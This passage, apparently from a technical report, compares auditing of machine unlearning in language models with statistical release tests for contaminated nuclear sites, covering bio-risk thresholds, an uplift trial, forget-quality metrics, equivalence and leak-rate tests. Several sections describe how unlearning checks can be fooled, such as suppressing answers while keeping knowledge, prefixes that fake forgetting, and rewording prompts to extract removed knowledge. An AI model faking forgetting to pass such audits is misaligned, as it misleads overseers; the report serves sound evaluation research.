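OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also tracks biological and chemical capabilities, and it has two levels. High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capability could introduce unprecedented new ones. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, as quoted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. The baseline is the tools available in 2021.

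Comparing a model with what was available at a fixed date in the past prevents a problem that surveyors know from reference areas. A contaminated field would pass if the surveyors used a contaminated neighboring field as the reference. Similarly, if a developer could compare its model with whatever else is available today, each dangerous release would raise the background for the next one, and a model could pass because its competitors were equally dangerous.

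These thresholds are the only candidates that refer directly to what a person could do. They would also flag a model that had lost what it learned from biology papers but could work out the missing steps. Their weakness is that they don't define "significantly" and "meaningful" numerically. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't yet specify in great detail, in advance, which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. It asks instead for a strong argument that the model is safe, and accepts that people may disagree about what counts as one.

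The companies also write and revise the limits themselves. Anthropic (2026) changed its threshold for novel weapons in May. The threshold had previously described help to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, which notes that Anthropic considers the change a clarification. That may be right, but a reader can't easily check whether a model near the threshold would get the same result under both wordings. A change to a numerical limit, such as from 25 millirem to 30, would be easy to see.

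Developers sometimes frame the decision as in Scenario A, asking whether they can rule out that a model exceeds the limit. OpenAI rated earlier models High for cyber capability, and later concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability in a new model.

Crossing a threshold doesn't oblige a developer to remove the knowledge. Anthropic's plan for the lower weapons threshold relies on classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, checks on trusted users, and security against theft of the weights. This resembles releasing a site for restricted use. But the NRC also caps the dose that people would receive if the restrictions failed, normally at 100 millirem a year. Anthropic recommends a strong argument that theft of the weights would not make catastrophe significantly more likely, but there is no numerical limit on how dangerous the model may be once a thief has switched off the classifiers.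 Unlearning would be most useful in that case, because it is meant to remove the knowledge from the weights.

### The missing dose model

To connect a test score to a capability threshold, a regulator would need a function that converts residual knowledge into harm, and no accepted one exists. Under the linear model of radiation risk, halving the cobalt halves the dose and the added risk, but removing half the steps of a weapon protocol might prevent an attack completely, or change nothing because the attacker can find those steps in a library. If harm depends on one missing step, regulators also need much lower error rates than for a site slightly over its limit.

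The nearest thing to a dose model is Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. He covers one scenario, in which a lone attacker or very small group starts an epidemic with an engineered virus. His model has six parameters:

1. how many people there are with a given level of training
2. what share of them could make the virus in a laboratory
3. how often practical obstacles or the police would stop them
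4. how many would try in a given year
5. how often an attack would grow into an epidemic
6. how many people the epidemic would kill

The sequence resembles the pathways in a radiological dose model, and a laboratory trial could in principle measure the second parameter.

Righetti asks what would happen if AI enabled an additional 10 percent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped attackers plan. He estimates that the annual chance of an epidemic from such an attack would rise from 0.15 to 1.0 percent, and that expected deaths would rise from about 2,000 to about 14,000 a year.

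In principle, a regulator could work backward from this to a limit. Suppose it accepted 1,000 added deaths a year and assumed that deaths rise in proportion to the number of newly capable graduates. Righetti's 10 percentage points correspond to 12,000 added deaths, so the limit would be about 0.8 points. He estimates that about 1 percent of graduates could already do the work. A trial would need about 3,500 people in each group to reliably detect a rise from 1.0 to 1.8 percent.

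The limit itself would be very uncertain. Righetti's 90 percent range for expected deaths with AI help runs from 1,200 to 305,000, a factor of about 250. If the limit varied by the same factor, it could be anywhere from 0.04 to 10 percentage points. Eleven reviewers, six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records, gave a median of 8,000 deaths and a range of 550 to 250,000.

Better data would narrow the range, but some inputs are hard to measure. Experts told the Federation of American Scientists (2026) that uncertain biological data and the role of hands-on skill make it difficult to quantify uplift or set credible baselines. No trial can measure how many people would attempt an attack.

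### Measuring uplift in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the second of Righetti's parameters directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked in a real laboratory for four hours a day without instruction. The AI group used the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

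The tasks imitated the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus that makes cells glow green. The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) did so.

The AI group did better on some other measures. Its success rate in growing cells was 68.8 percent, compared with 55.3 percent for the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A statistical model that pooled the tasks after the fact estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

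This was in effect a Scenario B test, because the null hypothesis was that AI doesn't help. Low statistical power makes release more likely in such a test. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent, but with the rates they found, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It would fail the retrospective power check that MARSSIM's 2020 draft required.

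The result gives some information about Righetti's threshold, which he had defined as the outcome of a trial like this one. He is also a senior author of this trial. A standard 95 percent interval for the difference between the groups runs from about −10 to +7 percentage points. Read literally, that excludes a 10-point rise. But participants did the tasks separately, with materials and equipment already in the room, and nobody made influenza. The models also dated from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues caution against using the result as an estimate of the worst case.

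People who used the AI models more did not succeed more often at growing cells, which Hong and colleagues take as evidence against a simple dose-response relationship. This evidence is limited because participants who were struggling may have asked more questions. It also doesn't show how success depends on how much a model knows, which is what a release limit would restrict. To study that, researchers would have to give one group the original model and another the unlearned version.

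Such a trial would be a poor routine test. It would need about 470 people in each group to detect a rise from 5 to 10 percent with 90 percent power, and developers released two new models during the eight weeks of this trial. It would be more useful for calibration. If researchers ran a few large trials with models that had different test scores, regulators could begin to relate a score to uplift, much as a laboratory relates counts to becquerels.

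### What a survey unit would be

Knowledge has no map like that of a survey unit, where someone can mark the edges with stakes and every spot inside has a known chance of selection. An auditor could divide knowledge in at least three ways.

Topics correspond best to harm. She could decide separately about "enhancing the transmissibility of influenza" and about nerve agents. But the boundaries between topics are unclear, because much of virology is also vaccine research, and a model can combine facts from several harmless-looking topics into something harmful.

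Data sources are easy to specify, since a developer can list the papers it wants the model to forget. Retraining a reference model without those papers requires such a list. But the same fact may occur in hundreds of other documents, so a model can pass the test for one source and still retain the knowledge.

Question sets are easy to measure, but the same questions both define the knowledge to be tested and serve as the samples of it. When 29 soil samples pass, they support a conclusion about the rest of the field because a random grid set their locations. To draw a similar conclusion from 200 passing questions, the auditor would have to define a larger population of questions first and draw the 200 from it at random. She might list every step in a protocol, have several experts write questions on each, generate many paraphrases, and keep the final selection secret from the developer. Each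 topic would then be a unit, with the questions as its sampling points.

She could also borrow MARSSIM's idea of classes and use each topic's history in the training data to decide how closely to test it. This record is better than a site's in one respect, because a developer that keeps its training set has a complete copy of what went in and can search it for a pathogen's name.

Many developers can't produce such a record. They may have built on another company's model, or trained on text that another model wrote. Since August 2025, European law has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but these summaries are far too coarse to locate one protocol.

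A clean record would also prove less for a model than for a site, because a model can infer a fact that no document states, whereas harmless metals in a field do not combine to form cobalt. Even developers who filter dangerous papers out before training would therefore have no "non-impacted" topics in MARSSIM's sense, and the auditor should test at least a few questions on every topic.

### Personal data

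For personal data, the law already provides a unit, the individual who can request erasure. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company must honor such a request unless an exception applies. Authorities have disagreed about whether this duty extends to the model itself. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued that a language model's weights contain no personal data, so people's rights apply to a system's inputs and outputs.

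The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, took a stricter view in a December 2024 opinion, saying that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous. A developer who claims that a model is anonymous must show that there is an insignificant likelihood both of extracting the personal data it was trained on and of obtaining that data through queries, intentionally or not. The assessment must consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used". In 2025 guidance, France's authority, the CNIL, recommended testing models with attacks that try to recover personal data.

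This is the closest any regulator has come to a release criterion for knowledge in a model. If a model is anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to the model itself, much as the NRC's control of a site ends when it terminates the license. The burden of proof is on the developer, as in Scenario A. The board requires authorities to judge each case separately and gives no figure for "insignificant". One successful extraction in a million attempts might be acceptable for a name that already appears in newspapers but unacceptable for a diagnosis. Developers have to guess which number their authority would accept.

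## Statistical tests of whether a model has forgotten

The outcome of a weak test of a model against an authority's limit depends on what the tester presumes, as it does at a nuclear site. Surveyors normally presume that a survey unit is contaminated (Scenario A), so an owner with poor data fails. Researchers who test unlearning have more often presumed that the model has forgotten, as in Scenario B, so a developer with poor data passes.

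| Null hypothesis | Result the developer needs | Effect of a small sample |
|---|---|---|
| The unlearned model answers like a retrained one | No rejection | Easier to pass |
| The claimed unlearning guarantee holds | No rejection | Easier to pass |
| The model knows no more about the targeted facts than about facts it never learned | No rejection | Easier to pass |
| The model differs from its reference by at least a set margin | Rejection | Harder to pass |
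| The model leaks in at least a set share of its answers | Rejection | Harder to pass |

### A p-value as a score

To build the TOFU benchmark, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-answer pairs about each. They then trained two small language models on these pairs. The developer's task is to make a model forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors (40, 200 or 400 questions). The reference is a model trained only on the remaining authors.

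For each question about a forgotten author, the tester calculates a truth ratio, with all probabilities adjusted for the length of the answer:

truth ratio = average probability of five wrong answers ÷ probability of the right answer, paraphrased

A model that retains information about the author gives a low ratio. The tester then compares the two models' ratios with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, whose statistic, D, is the largest gap between the two cumulative curves. If 70 percent of one model's ratios and 50 percent of the other's are below some value, and the gap is no larger anywhere else, D is 0.2. The p-value is the chance of a gap at least this large under the null hypothesis that both sets of ratios come from the same distribution. Maini and colleagues call this p-value "forget quality" and treat a high value as strong forgetting.

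But a high p-value only means that the data don't show a difference. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) gives an approximation for n questions:

forget quality ≈ 2 × e^(−n × D²)

If D is 0.2, forget quality is 0.40 with 40 questions, 0.0007 with 200 and 0.0000002 with 400, even though the model is equally far from the reference each time. *DP2Unlearning* (2025) counts a forget quality of 0.05 or higher as good forgetting, so this model would pass with 40 questions and fail with 200.

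A model that had forgotten nothing could pass a test with too few questions. For a Llama model trained on every author, Maini and colleagues report a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ on 400 questions, which corresponds to a D of about 0.33. The same D on 33 questions would give a p-value of about 0.055, and the model would pass at the 5 percent level. With three questions the test could never reject at that level, because even complete separation of the two models' scores would occur by chance one time in ten.

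In the original experiments, the small forget set of 40 questions was not easy to pass. No unlearned Llama model scored above 0.01 on it, because all of them were still far from the reference. With 200 questions, some models scored well but had lost much of their general ability. When asked about one author's future, an unlearned model repeated the word "running" over and over.

With a very large sample, by contrast, the test would reject even a genuine retrained model, because retraining twice gives two slightly different models. Surveyors using Scenario B can raise the action level to allow for natural variation in background, but forget quality has no allowance for variation between retrained models.

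Other researchers have changed the score without fixing this. *SOUL* (2024) compares a model's behavior on the forget and retain sets and reports 1 − p, so that a detectable difference counts as success. This requires the developer to produce some evidence, but with enough questions even a trivial amount of forgetting would score close to 1. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) shows that forget quality also depends significantly on whether the tester scores the original answers or paraphrases.

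Yang and Yeung describe later benchmarks, including MUSE and WMDP, as scoring a model's behavior against fixed references. *KUDA* (2026) combines several measures of forgetting on TOFU into a single "Forget Efficacy" score. A score like this doesn't improve just because the test has few questions. But without a margin of error, a reader can't tell how much it might change with different questions.

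### A limit on the best possible test

A developer could avoid the problem of weak tests by proving that even the best test would do badly. Pandey and colleagues define certified unlearning in this way. The null hypothesis is that a model came from retraining, and the alternative is that it came from unlearning. For each Type I error rate α, the trade-off function T(α) is the lowest Type II error rate that any test can achieve. If retraining and unlearning produce exactly the same distribution of models, testers can only guess, and T(α) is 1 − α. The developer chooses a curve f and has to prove that

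T(α) ≥ f(α) for every α from 0 to 1

This must also hold with the two hypotheses swapped, and for every possible deletion of up to an agreed number of examples. The proof may fail for a small share of possible datasets, and the developer states that share in advance.

One choice of f gives almost the same (ε, δ) guarantee that other researchers use. Pandey and colleagues prefer the f for distinguishing two bell curves of equal width whose centers are ε standard deviations apart. This f comes from their unlearning method. The developer uses one step of Newton's method, a standard optimization technique, to move the trained weights close to those that retraining would produce. The developer then proves that the remaining distance is at most r and adds random noise with a standard deviation of r/ε to every weight. An auditor who wants to know whether the weights came from unlearning or retraining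 has to distinguish two noise distributions whose centers are at most ε standard deviations apart.

The best test that wrongly rejects 5 percent of retrained models will detect an unlearned model 26 percent of the time at an ε of 1, and 64 percent of the time at an ε of 2. Under the older definition, with δ at zero, an ε of 1 limits detection to 13.6 percent. A certificate that gives a value of ε therefore also needs to specify the curve relating false rejections to detections.

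The new curve lets the developer add less noise. In simulations of simple regression models with 500 to 5,000 parameters and an ε of 0.75, models unlearned with bell-curve noise came closer to the retrained model's accuracy as the number of parameters grew, but models unlearned with the noise that the older definition requires did not.

### An audit that can refute a guarantee

Where a developer claims a guarantee for a neural network, an auditor can look for evidence against it. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, propose the following method:

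1. Set aside part of the training data and divide it into batches.
2. Pick half of the batches at random, train a model on them together with the rest of the data, and run the unlearning procedure to remove them.
3. Using only the finished model, guess which batches were in the training set. The auditor may skip batches she is unsure of.
4. Repeat this several times and average the number of correct guesses.

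If the unlearning worked, about half the auditor's guesses will be right. Sarmasarkar and colleagues calculate how often an auditor could be right for each value of ε, so a high score rules out every ε below some bound. The null hypothesis is that the true ε is no higher than the bound, and the audit wrongly rejects it at most 5 percent of the time. If a developer claims an ε of 1 and the audit returns a bound of 10, the audit rejects the claim. A bound of 0.2 would not confirm the claim, because the true ε could still be above 1.

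The tests used two small models, one that classifies photographs and one that predicts the next letter in Shakespeare. The photographs to be forgotten were a random tenth of the first model's training set. The table shows some of the lower bounds on ε.

| Unlearning method | Does it have a proof? | Photographs | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian-based update | Only for simpler models | 142.5 | 4.18 |
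| Further training on the retained data | No | 81.5 | 16.06 |
| Training to do worse on the forgotten data | No | 79.5 | 0.17 |
| Model clipping with noise | Yes | About 0 | Not tested |

An ε of 3 already gives almost no protection, so a bound of 142.5 refutes any useful claim. The proof for the Hessian-based method assumes a convex loss (an error surface with a single valley), which the photograph model doesn't have. The audit is most valuable here because a developer could cite the proof in good faith without noticing that it doesn't apply.

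The low bounds are harder to interpret. The audit gave model clipping a bound of about 0 even when its guaranteed ε was 100,000, a value too high to provide meaningful protection. Either the method protects data far better than its proof shows, or the audit was too weak to detect the leak. Sarmasarkar and colleagues investigated this with simpler models, where they expected the audit to come closer to the guarantee. For a linear regression with a certified ε of 100, their two auditing methods returned bounds of 2.3 and 1.1.

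The Shakespeare column shows the same danger. A method with no proof scored 0.17 on text and 79.5 on photographs, so an auditor who tested only the text would have seen almost nothing wrong. The number of runs also matters. An older auditing method still gave a bound of zero after ten runs without a wrong guess, because ten runs are too few to rule out luck.

More runs take a lot of computation. The auditor needed 50 rounds of training and unlearning to calibrate her guesses for the methods without a valid proof, and ten more to test them. For model clipping, she calibrated 50 times for each of the 20 ways to choose three batches out of six, or 1,000 times in all. This much computation is feasible for a small image classifier but not for a large language model. Repeated runs also test only the procedure, not any particular model it produces.

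### A rank test with facts the model never learned

Yang and Yeung tested a screen that works on a single finished model and needs no retraining. They used the retrained reference only to check the screen's results.

The tester measures the unlearned model's error on paraphrases of each targeted fact and subtracts the error of the base model, before it learned any of the invented facts. She does the same for other invented facts that the model was never taught. She then compares the two sets of differences with the Mann-Whitney test, which surveyors know as the Wilcoxon Rank Sum test. The untaught facts serve as the reference area. The null hypothesis is that the differences for the targeted facts are no lower than those for the untaught facts. If they are significantly lower, the model still holds some of the knowledge and fails the screen.

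Yang and Yeung ran the screen in 45 trials, covering nine small language models with several random seeds each. On questions kept sealed until then, the screen rejected the original model, which still had all its knowledge, in all 45 trials and accepted the retrained reference in 44. No misses in 45 trials is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 6.4 percent, or up to 28 percent if each model's seeds count as one observation.

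The first design could not have rejected any model. It compared four targeted facts with four untaught ones, and the lowest p-value such a test can produce is 1 in 70, or 1.4 percent. Because the screen covered up to 20 unlearned models at a time, rejecting one required a p-value below 0.05/20, or 0.25 percent. All 820 unlearned models therefore passed. With 16 untaught facts, the lowest possible p-value fell to 1 in 4,845, or 0.02 percent, and the screen rejected 498 of the same 820 models. Adding untaught facts takes little work, since the tester only has to run the models on them, so a developer has no good reason to use too few.

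The 322 models that passed the screen had not necessarily forgotten. Two retrained models typically differ by about 0.93 nats, and only 28 percent of the 322 were demonstrably within that distance of the level for untaught facts. The screen is also easy to fool, because it checks only for errors that are too low. Yang and Yeung took the original model and reduced the scores of the words in the forbidden answers, leaving the knowledge in place. This model passed the screen in 28 of 45 trials. When they added checks for other signs of damage or suppression, it still passed every check in 12 trials.

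The screen was more successful at detecting a second trick, in which a filter sends every question about a targeted subject to the base model and all others to the original model. It rejected this setup in 35 trials. Answers about targeted facts matched the base model exactly, but answers about untaught facts had drifted slightly during training, and the screen detected the mismatch.

The fixed pass marks did much worse than the screen. The retrained reference met them in only one trial. One mark required a model to end up close to the original after relearning the targeted facts. The original itself failed this mark in 31 trials, because any further training changes a model somewhat.

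Yang and Yeung then set the pass marks relative to the reference, with a tolerance based on how much retrained models differ. This time 38 of the 820 models passed, but 29 of those belonged to the model family whose retrained models varied most, which gave it the loosest tolerance. When they applied the strictest tolerance to every family, only four models passed. MARSSIM's allowance for variation between reference areas creates the same problem, since more variable background levels make a site easier to release.

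An auditor using the screen would also have to find, as a reference, untaught facts that are as easy to infer as the targeted ones. On TOFU, the screen rejected all 16 unlearned models in each of three runs, because the remaining authors make the forgotten answers easier to guess than answers on an entirely new subject.

### Requiring evidence of equivalence

To put the burden on the developer, the auditor can make a meaningful difference the null hypothesis. If Δ is the true difference between the unlearned model and its reference, the hypotheses are:

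null hypothesis: |Δ| ≥ δ

alternative hypothesis: |Δ| < δ

The auditor fixes the margin δ before the test. She then runs two one-sided tests (TOST), one to rule out that the model is at least δ above the reference and one to rule out that it is at least δ below. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) shows that passing both tests at the 5 percent level is the same as having a 90 percent confidence interval entirely within the margin, and recommends reporting that interval.

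Suppose the margin is 5 percentage points of accuracy, and the unlearned model scores 1 point above its reference with a standard error of 3. An ordinary test finds no significant difference, so under TOFU's reasoning the model would pass. But the 90 percent interval runs from about −4 to +6, past the margin, so the model fails the equivalence test. If the developer adds enough questions to reduce the standard error to 2, and the difference stays at 1 point, the interval shrinks to between −2.3 and +4.3 and the model passes. Under the equivalence test, the developer therefore benefits from a larger sample, as the owner of a clean site does under Scenario A.

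Few researchers have applied equivalence tests to unlearning, though Yang and Yeung's figure of 28 percent comes from one. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (July 2026) uses one with a margin of 5 points to compare experimental conditions. Its discussion of power shows how much data such a test can require. On one noisy measure, the researchers estimated that they would need about 40 classes of images to resolve the comparison, and they had ten. The paper suggests that nobody had used TOST for such claims in unlearning before, but at least one other paper had done so in June.

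That June paper, *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026), applies TOST to models that had learned from copyrighted books and then unlearned them, to test whether they again behaved like the original models to within 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. No measure passed. For similarity of plot in English, the average was 0.98 in the original model and 0.79 after unlearning, well outside the margin. For narrative voice in Dutch, the averages were 1.0 and 0.979, a gap of about a fifth of the margin, but the test still couldn't establish equivalence. The paper describes equivalence as rejected in every case, which goes too far for the Dutch result. The small, variable sample shows neither that the models are equivalent nor that they differ. Under this null hypothesis the developer still fails, but a regulator should not read the failure as proof of residual knowledge.

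An equivalence test on an average can also miss differences that cancel out. *Towards Reliable Testing of Machine Unlearning* (Mazhar and Galhotra, 2026) gives examples from models that make predictions from tables of personal data. In one model of drug use, education had little overall effect because it strongly lowered the predicted risk through conscientiousness and raised it about as much through sociability. In another model, age had a moderate influence on average but dominated the predictions for people under 40. An auditor who compares only averages could certify such a model as equivalent to its reference. To avoid this, she would need separate tests for subgroups or topics.

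### How many prompts without a leak

An auditor without a reference model can test the leak rate directly. She decides what counts as a leak, such as naming a patient's diagnosis, and measures how often the model does it.

Her result depends on how she collects answers. Many testers use greedy decoding, in which the model always produces its most likely next word and so gives one answer per question. Most deployed models choose among likely words at random. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) examined a Llama model from which other researchers had tried to remove knowledge of Harry Potter. The model seemed to have forgotten under greedy decoding, but it still produced correct answers when they sampled repeatedly. For 38 percent of the questions, the upper bound on the leak rate was above 10 percent.

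Their bound is the Clopper-Pearson limit, a standard calculation for yes-or-no results. It is the highest leak rate that the data can't exclude at the chosen confidence level. When n answers contain no leak, it is

upper bound = 1 − α^(1/n)

With 1,024 answers, no leaks and an α of 5 percent, the upper bound is 0.29 percent, and it can never be zero. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a sample without any harmful output gives a lower bound of zero, which is uninformative.

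A regulator could turn this into a release test that works like Scenario A. Suppose the highest acceptable leak rate is 0.1 percent:

null hypothesis: leak rate ≥ 0.1 percent

alternative hypothesis: leak rate < 0.1 percent

If the true rate is exactly 0.1 percent, the chance of seeing no leak in n independent prompts is 0.999ⁿ. This has to be 5 percent or less, so

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.999) = 2,994.2

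which rounds up to 2,995. The developer passes if the model answers 2,995 prompts without a single leak.

This test often fails good models. A model with a true rate of 0.01 percent, a tenth of the limit, has a 0.9999²⁹⁹⁵ chance of passing, or 74 percent, so it would fail 26 percent of the time. The auditor can make such failures rarer by using more prompts and allowing a leak or two, while keeping the chance that a model at the limit passes at 5 percent.

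| Leaks allowed | Prompts needed | Chance that a model with a 0.01 percent leak rate fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 26 percent |
| 1 | 4,742 | 8 percent |
| 2 | 6,294 | 3 percent |

The developer has to choose the row before testing. Suppose she plans for no leaks, finds one in 2,995 prompts, and then asks for another 1,747 prompts to qualify under the second row. A model whose leak rate is exactly at the limit would pass this two-stage test 7.6 percent of the time.

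The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognizes every leak. If her grading software misses one leak in five, the same clean result rules out only leak rates of 0.125 percent and above. A surveyor who overestimates a detector's efficiency makes the same kind of error.

Counting partial leaks takes many more answers than counting leaks as yes-or-no events. Scholten and colleagues give a bound for cases where an answer can reveal part of a record, such as 40 percent, but it adds a margin of √(ln(1/α) ÷ 2n). Reducing that margin to 0.1 percent would take about 1.5 million answers, so the auditor would usually do better to define a leak strictly as a yes-or-no event.

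### What the prompts represent

The bound applies only to the distribution from which the auditor drew the prompts. Scholten and colleagues sampled many answers to the same question, so each of their bounds holds for one fixed input. An auditor who wanted a separate limit of 0.1 percent for each of 200 questions, with a 5 percent risk of error across the whole set, would need 8,290 clean answers per question, or about 1.7 million in total. Those limits would not cover any other question.

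She could instead draw 2,995 different prompts at random from a large pool and take one answer to each. The result would apply to the average prompt in the pool, but only if the draws are independent. If she wrote 30 questions and had a model paraphrase each about 100 times, the answers to paraphrases of the same question would tend to agree. With a correlation of only 0.1 between them, the 2,995 answers would be about as informative as 275 independent ones, and the bound would rise from 0.1 percent to roughly 1.1 percent. The developer also must not see the pool, since training against it could suppress answers to those phrasings but not to others.

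The choice of pool depends on the harm. For a private person's diagnosis, the regulator may care how often the diagnosis turns up in ordinary use, and a random sample of real users' questions about people would be a reasonable pool. The limit on the leak rate would then have to reflect the volume of use. At a million such questions a day, a leak rate just under 0.1 percent could mean almost 1,000 leaks a day.

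For weapons knowledge, an average over ordinary prompts is much less useful. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 in the pool uses a phrasing that always produces the forbidden answer, and no other prompt does. The leak rate is 0.01 percent, and the model has a 74 percent chance of passing the 2,995-prompt test. Yet anyone who discovers the phrasing gets the answer on every attempt. A resident's radiation dose depends on average contamination because people don't seek out the most radioactive spot in the yard, but an attacker will keep rewording a question until something works. Random prompts, however many, can't bound that attacker's success rate, so an auditor testing for dangerous knowledge also has to try to extract it deliberately.

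## Experiments that try to recover removed knowledge

When an auditor tries hard to extract knowledge from a model and gets nothing, either the knowledge is gone or her methods were too weak to recover it. Surveyors have the same problem when a scan finds nothing, but they can use the scan's minimum detectable concentration (MDC) to estimate what concentration they could have missed. Elicitation has no equivalent measure yet. Researchers report what they tried and how much knowledge they recovered, and readers have to judge how strongly a failed attempt suggests that the knowledge is gone.

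The benchmark in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) makes results easier to compare by using a recovery rate, the proportion of the unlearned knowledge that a recovery attempt restores. Suppose a model scored 60 on a test before unlearning, 20 afterwards, and 50 after a recovery attempt. The attempt restored 30 of the 40 lost points, so the recovery rate is 75 percent.

### Changing the input

The simplest recovery attempts change only the model's input. In a *DUET* (2026) experiment, a language model scored about 40 on 500 questions about Harry Potter. With a prefix that made it act as though it had forgotten the subject, it scored 4.5. An instruction countering the prefix raised the score to 37.6, a recovery rate of 93 percent. The prefix had not changed the model's weights, but an auditor who saw only the score of 4.5 would not have known that. A second model, trained to behave as if the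 prefix were always there, kept its low score under the same instruction, though this was only one weak attempt and a stronger one might have succeeded.

Hsu and colleagues worked with photographs. For each deleted image, they compared how often two models recognized slightly altered copies:

residual knowledge ratio = share of copies the unlearned model recognizes ÷ share the retrained model recognizes

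If the unlearned model recognizes 60 of 100 copies and the retrained model recognizes 40, the ratio is 1.5. A ratio above 1 suggests that the unlearned model has kept some trace of the image. Calculating the ratio requires a retrained model, so an auditor could rarely use it on a large language model.

Hsu and colleagues also argue mathematically that the two models will inevitably disagree on some altered images, but their proof shows less than that, and the experiments are better evidence. The proof assumes that the models disagree on at least half of all possible inputs. Even then, for a certificate with an ε of 1 and a δ of 1 percent, it guarantees a disagreement near a given image only about 3 percent of the time.

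### Reading the model's internals

An auditor with access to the weights can examine the model's representations, the lists of numbers it computes from an input while producing an answer. The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict something from those numbers.

*Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) reports results from probing image models that had each unlearned one of ten kinds of picture. The original model recognized those ten kinds 88 percent of the time on average. Probes on the unlearned models recognized the removed kind 89 percent of the time on average for one unlearning method and 85 percent for another. These scores alone don't show that unlearning failed, because the probe learns from labeled examples of the removed kind, and a good image model can often supply useful features for a kind of picture it has never seen. The auditor also needs the probe's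 score on a model that never saw that kind.

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, include a retrained model for comparison. Their audit works as follows:

1. Collect passages from the data to be forgotten, along with other passages.
2. Run all of them through the original model and the unlearned one, and record the representations in the final layer.
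3. Train a probe on each model to tell which passages belonged to the forgotten data, and push the two probes to make the same predictions.
4. Calculate how much information the agreeing probes have about the right answer. This is the residual knowledge, which both models share.

The result is in bits. One bit settles an evenly balanced yes-or-no question, so the highest possible reading is 1. What the original model holds should divide into two parts:

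information in the original model = unlearned knowledge + residual knowledge

The table shows the results for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors. The last column is the sum of the two parts.

| Unlearning method | Forget quality | Unlearned knowledge, bits | Residual knowledge, bits | Sum, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
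| Gradient difference | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| NPO | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| SimNPO | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| RMU | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.89 |
| Retraining | 1.00 | Not given | 0.002 | |

All five unlearned models would easily pass the forget-quality threshold of 0.05 that some researchers accept, but their residual knowledge differs by a factor of five. The retrained model's residual knowledge, 0.002 bits, serves as a background reading, and even the best unlearned model has 40 times as much.

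The sums show a calibration problem. All five methods started from the same original model, so the sums should be equal, but they range from 0.63 to 0.89 bits. At least one must be wrong by 0.13 bits or more, which is larger than RMU's whole residual reading. The measurement also gives only a lower bound on residual knowledge, so a low reading is not enough to pass a model. Goel and colleagues argue that a lower bound suits an audit, because a high reading is enough to fail a model.

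The readings of residual knowledge partly predicted whether removed knowledge could be recovered. Goel and colleagues recovered it more often from models with higher readings, both when they trained the models further (correlations of 0.60 to 0.71) and when they altered the models' internal processing (0.45 to 0.56). A standard test of whether a text was in the training data predicted recovery by either method less well in all three model families.

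A probe can also succeed because a model recognizes a subject, even if the model knows little about it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models on text from which they had removed medical material. The largest models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Yet a probe could separate medical from non-medical words in these models almost as well as in a model trained on the unfiltered text. An auditor who relied on that probe would have wrongly concluded that the filtered models had the medical knowledge.

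### Why the answers disappear first

Psychologists have long distinguished between stored and accessible memories, and *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) applies the distinction to neural networks. A model can stop giving an answer well before it loses the underlying information.

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small models on an artificial language with known grammar rules, then continued training on text that used only half the rules. The models soon stopped generating text that used the omitted rules. But they could still interpret such text, and their internal representations of the rules began to fade only after orders of magnitude more training.

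The answers disappear because training pushes them steadily in one direction, while the representations fade because random jitter in the weights builds up. If a developer cuts the learning rate (the size of each training step) to a tenth, the answers take about 10 times as long to disappear, but the representations take about 100 times as long.

A model trained on English and French behaved similarly. After fewer than 100 steps of English-only training, it had almost stopped writing French, but it recovered immediately if French was added back to its training text at that stage. Relearning was much harder if French was added back later. Luo and colleagues found the same pattern in larger code-writing models only in some cases, and they studied ordinary further training rather than unlearning methods. Still, a developer who stops training as soon as the model no longer gives the answers may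 be stopping when the knowledge is easiest to recover.

### Training the model further

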